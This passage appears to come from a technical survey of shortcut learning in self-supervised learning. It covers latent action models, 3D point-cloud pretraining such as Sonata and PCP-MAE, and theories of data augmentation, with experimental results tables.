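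The output resembled the altered video, whereas a code containing only the motion would have produced the original robot after moving. The match was measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a loss of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. The match with the original later frame was 7.3 decibels lower than in ordinary reconstruction, which is more than five times the squared error. The match with the altered frame was only 1.9 decibels below what the model achieved when both frames came from the altered video.

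In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) are less worried that the codes contain the next frame. They joined the start of one video to the end of another and measured how much the prediction error rose at the cut. The error would barely rise if a code contained the whole next frame, but they found that the codes captured only a little of it. They also applied a code from a man walking left to a flying ball, and the ball then moved left. They add that a code that describes the next frame at a cut may not do so in ordinary video, where describing the motion is enough. The same objection applies to the robot swap, since robots don't normally change bodies between frames. The two papers tested different models, so both results can be right.

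*Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) avoids this objection with a simpler test. It gives the inverse model the same frame twice, so nothing moves and the code should be close to zero. DreamDojo, an existing model, produced a code 53% as large as a typical one. Shifting the picture by three pixels, as a slight camera movement would, produced a code of similar size. Codes were also more similar for different actions in the same recording (average cosine similarity 0.283) than for the same action in different recordings (0.132), so they depended more on the setting than on the action.

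### Moving backgrounds and action labels

Moving backgrounds can make the codes far less useful for control. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) tested LAPO, a standard latent action model, on simulated control tasks. Playing videos in the background cut its performance by a factor of 2.7. Also changing the camera position and colours cut it by a factor of 4.4.

The paper's remedy is to separate the scene into objects before learning the codes. One version represents each object by its own vector, called a slot, and improved on LAPO by 50% with moving backgrounds and 52% with all the distractions. Another version, which masks the image instead, also gained 50% with moving backgrounds but only 26% with all the distractions. The researchers think the slots held up better because they build on DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder whose features change less with appearance.

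This fits the analysis by Lee and colleagues, in which the disturbance depends on how often the background changes and how strongly the representation responds when it does. Engineers can't control how often the background changes in internet videos, but they can choose the encoder. In the same paper, a model trained on DINOv2 features concentrated on the robot and the objects it handled, while one trained on pixels often concentrated on the background.

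Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* that the model needs some real action labels during pretraining. All their methods worked well without distractors, which suggests that testing on clean videos hides the problem. *Segment to Focus* aims to avoid the need for labels by using segmentation to focus the model on the relevant parts of the picture.

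Lee and colleagues suggest that action labels help because a label stays the same whatever the background, so a code that predicts it well has to be fairly consistent across backgrounds. Optical flow can replace the labels without human annotation, although a moving background also produces flow. One can also record the same motion against two backgrounds and use the code from one recording to reconstruct the other, which makes background information useless for the reconstruction. In a small grid world with one row of random pixels, an ordinary model increasingly encoded those pixels as they got brighter, while models trained with action labels or paired recordings did not.

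In the debiased model from the 2026 paper on DreamDojo, the code for a repeated frame was 4% as large as a typical code, down from 53%. The model also responded 3.6 to 8.3 times more weakly to small camera shifts. Sharing a recording raised the similarity of two codes by 0.014 more than sharing an action did, down from 0.151. But the similarity between codes for the same action in different recordings hardly changed (0.131, compared with 0.132 before), so the model had mostly stopped encoding the setting without getting better at recognising the action.

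## Height and surface direction in 3D point-cloud training

In 3D scans, the cue is the position of each point, which a network needs to process the scan. Researchers therefore can't remove it, whereas they could black out the bars in a video without losing anything the network needed.

### Why a program cannot hide the positions

A point cloud is a list of points that a depth camera or laser scanner (LiDAR) measures on the surfaces around it. Each point has three coordinates, and often a colour and a surface normal, which is the direction the surface faces.

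An image stores its colours in a regular grid, so a pixel's neighbours are always in the same places, whatever the picture shows. A point cloud has no grid, so the network needs the points' coordinates to determine which ones are close together. These coordinates remain when a program blanks out the colours and normals in part of the cloud, and they still trace the outline of a sofa, for example, whereas blanking out part of a photograph leaves nothing there.

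In *Sonata*, Wu, DeTone and colleagues (2025) argue that self-supervised training on point clouds can lead to a "geometric shortcut", in which the encoder represents little more than simple geometry, such as a point's height or the direction of its surface. This could happen in a common pretext task, where a program makes two views of a room by cropping, rotating and recolouring it, and trains the encoder to give the same spot the same vector in both. The program usually rotates rooms around the vertical axis and tilts them only slightly, because floors and ceilings have a natural orientation. A spot on a tabletop therefore stays at about the same height and still faces upwards. An encoder that represents only height and surface direction can match many spots without distinguishing a table from a desk.

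Wu and colleagues call this a collapse of the representation, though the vectors still vary with height and direction.

### What fine-tuning had hidden

One warning sign was that the training loss fell quickly to a good value, even when researchers made the task harder. To see what earlier encoders had learned, Wu and colleagues picked a point on the arm of a sofa and coloured every other point in the room by how similar its vector was to that point's vector. The similar points were those whose surfaces faced the same way with Contrastive Scene Contexts (2021), and those at the same height with Masked Scene Contrast (2023). With Sonata, the similar points were on the arms of sofas.

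They then compared linear evaluation with fine-tuning on ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans. The network labels each point as one of 20 categories, such as wall or table. The measure, mean intersection over union (mIoU), divides the number of correctly labelled points in each category by the number assigned to that category in the prediction, the true labels or both, then averages over the categories.

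| Pretraining | Network | Linear evaluation (mIoU, %) | Fine-tuning (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | SparseUNet | – | 72.3 |
| PointContrast | SparseUNet | 5.6 | 72.3 |
| Contrastive Scene Contexts | SparseUNet | 12.6 | 72.8 |
| Masked Scene Contrast | SparseUNet | 14.1 | 75.7 |
| None | Point Transformer V3 | – | 77.6 |
| Masked Scene Contrast | Point Transformer V3 | 21.8 | 78.2 |
| Sonata | Point Transformer V3 | 72.5 | 79.4 |

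Masked Scene Contrast and Sonata score almost the same after fine-tuning because the 1,201 labelled scans are enough to reach 77.6% without any pretraining. The three fine-tuned results for Point Transformer V3 differ by less than two points, while the two linear scores differ by more than 50. With 1% of the labelled scans, fine-tuning reached 45.3% from Sonata but only 25.8% from random weights.

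### Sonata's remedies, step by step

Sonata trains a student network to match a slowly updated teacher, as in BYOL. The teacher receives large crops of the scene, while the student receives small crops, or large crops with some patches masked. For each point in the student's view, the program uses the original coordinates to find the nearest point in the teacher's view. It then trains the student to assign its point to the same cluster that the teacher assigns to the matched point.

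This setup made the shortcut worse at first, so the researchers added several remedies:

1. They removed the decoder. Networks for point clouds usually have an encoder that merges points into fewer, coarser ones, and a decoder that restores the full resolution. Without the decoder, the loss applies to the coarse points, each of which summarises a small region and has lost much of the fine geometry.
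2. They restored some detail by copying the coarse features back to the finer points and joining them with the features from the encoder's previous stage. They call this up-casting.
3. They shifted masked points at random. All points get slight noise, but masked ones get twice as much, because without colours the network is most likely to fall back on position.
4. They made the task harder during the first 5% of training. Masked patches grew from 10 to 40 cm across, and the masked share rose from 30% to 70%. While the masks are small, the network can use the colours of nearby visible points, and the researchers wanted it to form this habit before the task became hard.

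The conference version, *Sonata* (2025), gives the linear evaluation score on ScanNet after each change:

| Change, added to those above | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| Masked Scene Contrast with Point Transformer V3 | 21.8 |
| Student and teacher instead of the old task | 12.7 |
| More masked views and small crops | 20.7 |
| Decoder removed | 60.4 |
| Features up-cast twice | 63.1 |
| Extra noise on masked points | 63.6 |
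| Larger masks and a larger masked share, introduced gradually | 66.3 |
| Other training settings, more data and a larger network | 72.5 |

Removing the decoder accounts for most of the improvement, but besides hiding fine geometry, it increased the number of features in the loss from 96 per point to 512, and a longer vector can hold more information. Up-casting the features a third time is a better test of the geometric explanation. This added still more features, at a finer resolution, and the score fell from 63.1% to 57.1%. More features alone evidently don't guarantee a better representation, and the drop is what one would expect if fine detail brings back the shortcut.

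The extra noise added only half a point. If the coordinates are in metres, as the mask sizes are, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. Noise of that size typically tilts the line between two points 2 cm apart by about 35 degrees, which obscures the direction of the surface at that scale. But it hardly affects height, since a tabletop is still far above the floor.

The gradual schedule also mattered less than the harder task. Masking 70% from the start gave 64.2%, and working up to it gave 64.4%. Using the larger patches from the start gave 64.9%, and working up to them gave 65.4%.

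Sonata's encoder still captured geometry. In a separate experiment, a decoder could reconstruct a scene's surfaces from the encoder's frozen features. The encoder captured flat details less well. Meta's summary for a wider audience, Project Aria's *Sonata* (2025), gives the example of a poster on a wall, which barely shows up in Sonata's features but does show up in those of the image encoder DINOv2.

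### Hidden patches whose centres reveal the shape

Position causes a related problem in masked autoencoders for point clouds, which usually train on single objects. Point-MAE, the standard method, picks well-spaced points as centres and groups each with its nearest neighbours to form a patch. As in MAE, a decoder restores the hidden patches, but it also receives their centres, which indicate where to put the points.

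MAE for images also gives the decoder the positions of the hidden patches, but these come from a fixed grid that is the same for every image. In a point cloud, the patch centres are points on the object, so if a chair is cut into 64 patches, their centres show its rough shape. *Applying Plain Transformers to Real-World Point Clouds* (2023) had already identified the decoder's use of these positions as a possible leak.

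In *PCP-MAE*, Zhang, Zhang and Yan (2024) tested how much the centres reveal by hiding every patch and removing the encoder. The decoder, trained with only the centres as input, still reconstructed the objects well. An image decoder can't do this, because it would receive the same input for every picture. The point-cloud decoder can therefore do well at reconstruction even if the encoder learns little about the object.

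One remedy is to make the encoder predict the centres of the hidden patches and to give the decoder these predictions instead of the real centres. The encoder sees the shape of each hidden patch but not its position. The method also stops the reconstruction loss from adjusting the predictions, since the network could otherwise use them to pass other information to the decoder.

PCP-MAE reached 90.35% accuracy after fine-tuning on the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, a set of scanned objects in 15 categories, which is 5.17 points above the published score for Point-MAE. About two thirds of that gain seems to come from different augmentation. *Mitigating Positional Leakage in 3D Masked Autoencoders for Robust Representation Learning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Point-MAE scored 88.58% when both methods used the same augmentation, which leaves 1.8 points for predicting the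 centres.

Yan and colleagues also measured how much the decoder relies on position. They added increasing noise either to the position vectors or to the encoder's output and recorded how much the reconstruction error grew:

$$\text{RRS} = \frac{A_{\text{pos}}}{A_{\text{pos}} + A_{\text{enc}}}, \qquad A_x = \int_0^{\sigma_{\max}} \big[D(\sigma_x) - D(0)\big]\, d\sigma_x$$

Here $D(\sigma_x)$ is the reconstruction error when noise of standard deviation $\sigma_x$ is added to $x$, which is either the position vectors (pos) or the encoder's output (enc). Point-MAE scored 0.87, so the error was nearly seven times as large with noise in the positions as with noise in the encoder's output. The score depends on the scale of the two sets of vectors, so it doesn't mean that 87% of the useful information came from the positions.

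MPL-MAE replaces each centre's coordinates with its rank along each axis. Centres at heights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 become 1, 2 and 3, which keeps their order but not their distances. Using ranks alone lowered the reliance score to 0.56, and adding a gate that can withhold the position from the decoder lowered it to 0.54. Ranks still contain a good deal of information about an object's shape, which may be why the score didn't fall further.

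| Method | Linear evaluation (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Point-MAE | 76.5 | 88.58 |
| PCP-MAE | 81.0 | 90.35 |
| MPL-MAE | 82.5 | 90.35 |

These accuracies are also for the hardest version of ScanObjectNN. The last two methods differ before fine-tuning but tie after it, so fine-tuning again hides part of the difference.

### Training on images and points together

Height and surface direction do little to distinguish a poster from the wall behind it, so a task that requires such details should make the shortcut less useful. *Concerto* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps Sonata's training and adds a second task. It uses the camera's position to find which points appear in each patch of a photograph, averages their vectors, and trains the network to predict DINOv2's representation of that patch from the average. After pretraining, the encoder needs only the point cloud.

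Concerto scored 77.3% in linear evaluation on ScanNet, nearly matching the 77.6% of a network trained entirely on labels. Sonata scored 72.5%, and joining Sonata's vectors with DINOv2's gave 75.9%. In a smaller experiment, the score was 70.9% without images, 73.5% with a fifth of the images and 75.6% with all of them.

However, *Utonia* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plotted the features of both Sonata and Concerto and found patterns that still followed height strongly. The evidence is visual, and the paper does not measure how much the height cue harms either encoder. The cue may do little harm within rooms, because height helps to tell a floor from a ceiling, but it is less useful for a scanned object that could be lying on its side.

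Utonia is a single encoder for rooms, streets and separate objects. Its training turns objects to any orientation but tilts rooms by less than three degrees, so the encoder can still use height where it is informative. Height proved to be a shortcut on the hardest version of ScanObjectNN but not on PartNetE, where objects stand upright. Limiting objects to the mild rotations used for rooms lowered linear evaluation accuracy on ScanObjectNN from 66.9% to 63.0% but raised the PartNetE score from 44.6% to 47.5%.

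The Utonia experiments also exposed the opposite weakness, over-reliance on colour. Sonata's remedies push the network to rely on colours and normals instead of position, and Concerto uses the same remedies. Removing the colours from ScanNet cut Concerto's linear score from 77.3% to 36.8%. Concerto still reached 77.5% when all its weights were fine-tuned on colourless scans, so fine-tuning would have hidden this problem too.

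Utonia's remedy is to drop colours and normals at random during pretraining. In a test with 200 indoor categories, a small version of Utonia trained without dropping colours scored 34.7% on coloured scans and 9.3% on colourless ones. With dropping, the scores were 34.9% and 31.7%, so the encoder learned to work without colour and performed no worse with it.

### Distance from the scanner

Outdoor LiDAR adds another geometric cue, point density, which falls with the square of the distance because the scanner's beams spread out. Lemke, Liniger and colleagues (2026) found in *Vernata* that Sonata-style encoders represent this density. Two patches of similar ground get different vectors if one is close to the robot and the other is far away.

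To counter this, they gave the student thinned-out scans and trained it to match the teacher's output for the full scans. They also added a task like Concerto's, but with more detailed image features. The table shows linear evaluation results on TartanGround (simulated outdoor scenes) and Waymo (street scans).

| Training | TartanGround (mIoU, %) | Waymo (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonata, trained further on outdoor scans | 48.8 | 49.8 |
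| With thinned-out scans | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| With image features | 53.4 | 56.5 |
| With both, and a memory of earlier batches | 54.7 | 57.1 |

Thinning helped only a little, and even the full method left a clearly visible difference between dense and sparse regions. The thinning may have been too mild. By the end of training, it kept 50% to 70% of the points, which imitates moving a surface 1.2 to 1.4 times as far away. Ground 25 metres from the scanner is five times as far away as ground at 5 metres and gets about a twenty-fifth of the points, although Lemke and colleagues evened out some of that difference by merging points into 10 cm cells.

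## Augmentation as a defence: what it removes, what it costs and whether scale replaces it

Many remedies for shortcuts are forms of data augmentation, including thinning out a LiDAR scan, colour dropping and random shifts. They work because a cue that changes independently in each view no longer helps a network match the views. However, training then does less to make the network represent that cue, even if a later task depends on it.

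### Measuring what two views share

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, describe this effect using mutual information, which measures how much one view reveals about the other:

$$I(v_1; v_2) = \sum_{v_1, v_2} p(v_1, v_2)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v_1, v_2)}{p(v_1)\,p(v_2)}$$

If the views $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the views share no information. Suppose a picture's main colour is one of eight equally common colours.

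1. If the program leaves the colours alone, both views have the same colour and share 3 bits.
2. If it gives each view a new random colour, the colours share 0 bits.
3. If it recolours each view only half the time, the colours agree in 34% of pairs, compared with 12.5% by chance, and share about 0.23 bits.

In the third case, augmentation removes more than 90% of the shared information even though half of the views keep their original colour.

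From this, Tian and colleagues derive what they call the InfoMin principle. For a downstream task with labels $y$ and pictures $x$, the best views solve

$$\min_{v_1, v_2} I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

Each view should keep all the information in the image about the label, and the two views should share as little else as possible. The encoder misses information needed for the task if the views share too little, and also learns irrelevant details if they share too much.

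In one experiment, pairs of 64-pixel patches were cut from high-resolution photographs at increasing distances from each other, which reduced the information they shared. As the distance grew, accuracy on later classification tasks rose and then fell, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels. Accuracy on ImageNet also peaked at intermediate strengths of cropping and colour jitter.

The principle only identifies the best views for a known task. Tian and colleagues illustrated this with videos of a digit moving over a fixed photograph. They controlled which factors the two views had in common, then tested a frozen encoder on all three:

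| What the views share | Digit errors (%) | Background errors (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |

Digits and backgrounds each have ten classes, so random guessing has a 90% error rate. When the views shared all three factors, the encoder learned the background and almost nothing about the digit. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background serves as a shortcut because it contains more information.

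This result also reveals a weakness in the theory, which assumes that encoders keep all the information the views share. Here the encoder dropped the digit although both views contained it, which is another case of feature suppression. Changing the background between views removes irrelevant detail and also enables the encoder to learn the digit.

Tian and colleagues also trained a network to create views that share as little information as possible, much as Minderer and colleagues trained their lens to make the pretext task harder. Without labels, this network often removed too much information, and its results varied greatly between runs. When it was given red, green and blue channels, its views led to 82.4% accuracy on a ten-class dataset, compared with 81.5% for the original channels. Adding a few thousand labels, so that the network could learn what to preserve, raised this to 86.0%.

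### What augmentation leaves fixed

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, asked what an encoder learns if training goes perfectly. In their model, hidden factors generate each picture. The factors that augmentation never changes are the content $c$, and those that it may change are the style $s$. The original picture is $x = f(c, s)$ and the augmented one is $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$, where $f$ turns factors into pixels.

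They then consider an encoder $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2^2 - H(g(x))$$

The first term penalises different outputs for the two views. $H$ is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they spread evenly over the available space. InfoNCE approximates this loss as the number of negatives grows. The theorem states that the best encoder captures all of the content and none of the style, though possibly in a rearranged form. The proof goes roughly like this:

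1. An encoder can ignore style and spread the content evenly over its output space. Both views then get the same output and the entropy is at its maximum, so no encoder can have a lower loss.
2. Any other encoder that reaches this loss must also give both views the same output. If its output depended on style anywhere, some random change of style would alter it.
3. Its outputs must also fill the space evenly, which it can only achieve by using all of the content.

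The theorem requires several assumptions:

- Each picture corresponds to exactly one combination of factors, and the factors vary smoothly.
- Augmentation never changes content, and every style factor has some chance of changing, including by small amounts.
- The encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are content factors.
- The data are unlimited, and training finds the lowest possible loss.

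The third assumption explains why the theorem does not contradict Robinson and colleagues, who proved that an encoder can reach the minimum loss while suppressing a feature. In their proof, a single feature can fill the whole output space, but here it takes all the content together to fill it. Nobody knows how many content factors real photographs have, so in practice an encoder may well have too few outputs or too many.

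### Crops of rendered scenes

To test common augmentations, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered scenes that each showed one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a cow, under a coloured spotlight. They trained encoders with InfoNCE and measured what the representations contained. The table's class column gives accuracy (chance is 0.14), and the other columns give the share of variance explained, from 0 to 1.

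| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the encoder represented the background colour perfectly but none of the other measured properties. Adding colour distortion removed this cue and raised class accuracy from chance to 100%. This is a much clearer case of the shortcut that Chen and colleagues suspected in SimCLR. However, the scenes are far simpler than photographs, and training on crops alone harmed SimCLR less on ImageNet.

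The result is hard to reconcile with the theorem. Cropping does not change an object's class, so class should count as content and the encoder should have kept it in every row. When the researchers re-rendered the scene with the object and spotlight moved, instead of cropping the picture, class accuracy was 1.00. They suggest that changes to pixels break the theorem's assumptions, for example by altering several factors together or by producing colour combinations that the renderer never would.

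They also conclude that crops and colour distortion together isolate class as the only content. But the encoder kept other properties, including the object's position (0.69) and, with small crops, the spotlight's position (0.93). The encoder had eight outputs, and in their experiments with artificial data, encoders used spare outputs to represent style.

### How strong augmentation should be

In the 2025 theory by Cui and colleagues, stronger augmentation tends to shrink the distance between pictures of the same category but increase the distance between views of one picture. The theory doesn't require a clean division into content and style.

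To see why, we can think of each picture as a set of parts, such as a car's windscreen, headlights and wheels. A small crop of just a wheel can closely resemble a wheel cropped from another car, whereas a large crop contains several parts that may differ between cars. But two small crops of the same car may show a wheel and a windscreen, which look nothing alike.

Cui and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 with different crop sizes and probabilities of colour jitter. Both distances changed as the theory predicts, and the settings with the smallest sum of the two distances gave the highest accuracy.

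Their treatment of colour is less convincing. They argue that colour distortion halves their upper bound on the distance between matching parts of two images. However, their derivation scales each pixel by its own factor, while the distortion they define has only one factor per colour channel, so the halving does not follow.

### From patching a task to defining it

Augmentation had a smaller role in the early pretext tasks. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers mostly invented a task, noticed or suspected a shortcut, and altered the images to block it. The patch-position task can be defined without colour dropping, and the jigsaw task without gaps between tiles.

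In contrastive learning, the augmentations create the task. Without them, the two views of a picture would be identical, so a network could match them pixel by pixel. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) describes view augmentation as a flexible way to define the task. Random crops, for example, produce pairs of neighbouring regions and pairs where one view shows a detail of the other. Each augmentation blocks shortcut cues and also determines what the encoder should ignore.

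Practice in 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Sonata and Utonia alter colours during training, while masked methods such as MAE and I-JEPA use only random cropping and resizing besides masking.

### The lens applied to SimCLR

SimCLR uses hand-chosen augmentations, so Minderer and colleagues trained their lens against SimCLR to test whether the lens would learn similar ones. It mostly reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail. SimCLR already includes colour jitter and blur, so the lens had learned two of its augmentations without anyone specifying them.

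Ordinary SimCLR reached 68.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Every version with the lens scored lower, and larger changes to the images lowered accuracy more. When the researchers removed SimCLR's own blur and colour jitter, adding the lens helped, but not enough to beat the standard recipe. They think SimCLR's designers had already tuned the augmentations so well for ImageNet that any further change was harmful.

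On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, SimCLR went by shape 28.9% of the time, and the lens raised this to over 40%. As with the lens's other pretext tasks, that share could rise because the encoder got worse at recognising textures. Fine-tuned results on a collection of 19 tasks are better evidence:

| Tasks | SimCLR | SimCLR with the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 51.1 | 50.0 |
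| Specialised images | 74.7 | 76.9 |
| Structured tasks | 33.8 | 40.2 |
| Average of all 19 | 48.8 | 51.5 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the structured tasks, which include counting objects and judging distances. SimCLR's augmentations may therefore suit ImageNet while leaving shortcuts that matter elsewhere. Minderer and colleagues call this an informal case study, and it covers only one encoder size.

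### Destroying features some of the time

According to the InfoMin principle, augmentation should preserve the information the downstream task needs. Tamkin and colleagues argue in *Feature Dropout* that this cannot fully explain why augmentation works, because the augmentations people use in practice don't follow the principle.

They give three reasons. Colour and brightness help to identify bird species or the time of day, yet contrastive methods routinely change both. Repeatedly brightening any picture eventually turns it white, so an encoder truly unaffected by brightness changes would have to represent all pictures alike. And researchers could make encoders ignore colour by converting every picture to grey, but they usually avoid this because colour is useful.

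On their account, augmentation removes features at random, which forces the encoder to learn several, but leaves each one in place often enough to be worth learning. The eight-colour example fits this, because a little shared information remained when the program recoloured only half of the views.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 pictures with an added shape, digit or letter. One set of encoders used SimCLR's standard augmentations, and the other used the adversary from *Viewmaker Networks*, which often drew over the added object, making it hard to identify. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy on the CIFAR-10 category and on the added object.

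| Pictures | Category, standard (%) | Category, adversary (%) | Object, standard (%) | Object, adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added object | 86.2 | 84.5 | – | – |
| Shape | 76.0 | 79.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Digit | 58.8 | 69.3 | 86.7 | 94.3 |
| Letter | 74.8 | 71.9 | 94.1 | 96.9 |

Obscuring the digit some of the time improved recognition of both the digit and the picture behind it. Results for letters were mixed, and the standard augmentations did slightly better on plain pictures, so the adversary is not better in every case.

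The contrast was greater for recordings of spoken digits over background noise. Masking random frequencies and stretches of time, a standard augmentation for speech, gave 97.0% accuracy on speech alone but 10.1%, chance level for ten digits, once noise was added. The adversary reached 60.8% on the digits and 97.0% on the type of noise.

A mathematical model in the paper shows how noise in one feature can speed up the learning of another. The contrastive loss trains all features through the same matching probability $p$, and its gradient with respect to the matching pair's similarity is proportional to $1 - p$. If an easy feature raises $p$ to 0.99, only 0.01 of the signal remains for the others. If noise in that feature lowers $p$ to 0.6, the signal is 40 times as strong. The model is linear, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how real encoders behave.

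The two accounts mostly differ in their assumptions about what is known in advance. Removing a cue every time makes sense if there is one known task and the cue is useless for it. Removing each cue only some of the time seems better if people will use the encoder for many unknown tasks.

### Training with crops alone

Most of the evidence that contrastive methods need colour augmentation comes from ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more data removes that need, using DINOv2. This method trains a student network to match the output of a slowly updated teacher, comparing two large and eight small crops of each picture, and to predict the teacher's representations of hidden patches.

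They trained it in four ways:

- "Original" changes the colours of each crop independently, and also blurs and mirrors some of them.
- "Shared" uses the same changes, but applies identical ones to all crops of a picture.
- "Crop + Resize" only crops the picture and enlarges or shrinks the crops at random.
- "Crop" cuts the crops at a fixed scale.

These are linear evaluation results after training on 142 million pictures. The last column leaves out the hidden-patch task.

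| Training | ImageNet (%) | Plant and animal species (%) | Segmentation (mIoU, %) | ImageNet, no hidden patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 73.6 | 45.6 | 84.0 |
| Shared | 84.0 | 73.6 | 44.8 | 82.6 |
| Crop + Resize | 83.5 | 71.1 | 44.4 | 82.6 |
| Crop | 83.4 | 71.4 | 43.5 | 82.1 |

Using cropping as the only augmentation lowered scores by one point on ImageNet and about two on the other two tasks. SimCLR had lost almost 28 points when trained on ImageNet's own images with only resized crops. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by adding variety to small datasets, and that teaching the encoder to ignore colour is secondary.

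"Shared" is the most informative setting for shortcuts, though it wasn't designed to test for them. When one crop of a picture is tinted green, the others are too, so colour remains an excellent cue for matching them. The tint may even make matching easier. If DINOv2 were prone to this shortcut, "Shared" should do badly, but it trailed "Original" by only 1.3 points after training on ImageNet, 1.0 on a larger version of ImageNet and 0.4 on the 142 million pictures.

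This suggests that colour is not a serious shortcut for DINOv2, even without a huge dataset. It does not show that scale would stop SimCLR from using this shortcut, and there is no obvious reason why more data would, since more images don't make colour less useful for matching two crops. The difference may come from the training method. BYOL, which also trains a student to match a teacher, lost much less accuracy than SimCLR when colour distortion was removed.

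Poorly chosen training settings can also make augmentation look more necessary than it is. When Moutakanni and colleagues trained on ImageNet with resized crops but no colour changes, using the settings meant for larger datasets, accuracy was 49.6%. Removing the colour changes seemed to lower accuracy by 29 points. Changing the learning rate alone raised accuracy to 74.2%, and using all the settings tuned for ImageNet raised it to 78.7%.

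Augmentation beyond cropping still helps slightly, and it helps more as networks get larger. The gap between "Original" and the better of the two crop-only settings was 0.6 points for the smaller networks and 1.5 for the largest. Longer training on ImageNet without colour changes also lowered accuracy, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Cropping is itself an augmentation, so the experiment doesn't show that DINOv2 could learn from unaltered pictures.

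### Tasks that need the lost information

Moutakanni and colleagues also tested their encoders on tasks that DINOv2's designers had not used to tune its augmentations. All four encoders in this comparison trained on the larger version of ImageNet.

| Later task | Original | Shared | Crop + Resize | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 80.3 | 78.9 | 76.3 | 85.1 |
| Logos | 80.1 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 76.9 |
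| Retail products (RP2K) | 92.8 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 93.4 |
| Fire risk from aerial images | 59.0 | 60.8 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| Chest X-rays (VinDr) | 80.0 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 83.3 | 85.6 | 84.1 | 83.0 |

They conclude that the usual augmentations are harmful on most such tasks. The harm is usually small and doesn't always come from changing colours. For traffic signs, dropping the colour changes but keeping random resizing lowered accuracy by 4 points, and dropping the resizing as well raised it by almost 9. Logos showed the opposite pattern, with the lowest score for fixed-scale crops, so no single choice was best for every task.

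The encoders also seem to discard less than the theory of content and style suggests. To measure invariance, the researchers compared the representations of 16 augmented copies of each picture. The average cosine similarity was 0.69 with "Original" and 0.56 with "Crop". An encoder that ignored the augmentations completely would score 1, so even with the full set of augmentations, the representations kept much of the variation, as one would expect if augmentations act as feature dropout.

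According to Moutakanni and colleagues' summary of the literature, Xiao and colleagues (2020) found that the wrong augmentations can make representations worse, and Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) found the same for badly chosen crops. One response is to use structured augmentations that let the encoder separate style from content without discarding style. Another is to enforce invariance to different augmentations at different depths of the network, which improved accuracy.

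### Traces of the camera

Accuracy on object recognition doesn't reveal everything an encoder has learned. Ramos and colleagues, who found traces of resizing in many encoders, also looked for traces of the camera. They hid the central 95% of each photograph to limit clues from its subject, then trained linear classifiers to predict which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifier exceeded 20% with every encoder trained on captions and 30% with some of them, but it didn't reach 30% with any self-supervised encoder.

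They also took whole photographs and counted how many of the ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not:

| Encoder | Training | Neighbours from the same camera type (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 70.0 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 59.0 |
| MoCo v3 | Self-supervised | 58.3 |
| ConvNeXt | Labels | 57.1 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 54.1 |
| ViT | Labels | 53.1 |

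These traces can interfere with later tasks. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one photograph of each to search for the other. Every encoder did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. One model that had been nearly perfect fell below 85%.

They suspect that augmentation explains the difference between the groups. Self-supervised methods change colours and geometry drastically, while the caption-trained encoders they tested used milder changes or none. The table supports this only loosely, because SigLIP and MoCo v3 are almost equal and the encoders also differ in their training data and architecture. The researchers also tested the idea more directly by training a caption model with and without augmentation, and augmentation reduced the traces. Stojnić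 and colleagues' explanation, that training on captions rewards an encoder for using links between a picture's subject and its processing, could also be partly right.

The DINOv2 encoder in this comparison was trained with the usual strong augmentations. An encoder trained with cropping alone might learn to match crops partly by the traces they share, but neither paper tested this. Running the camera tests on the four encoders that Moutakanni and colleagues trained would show whether colour changes and blur remove cues that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure.
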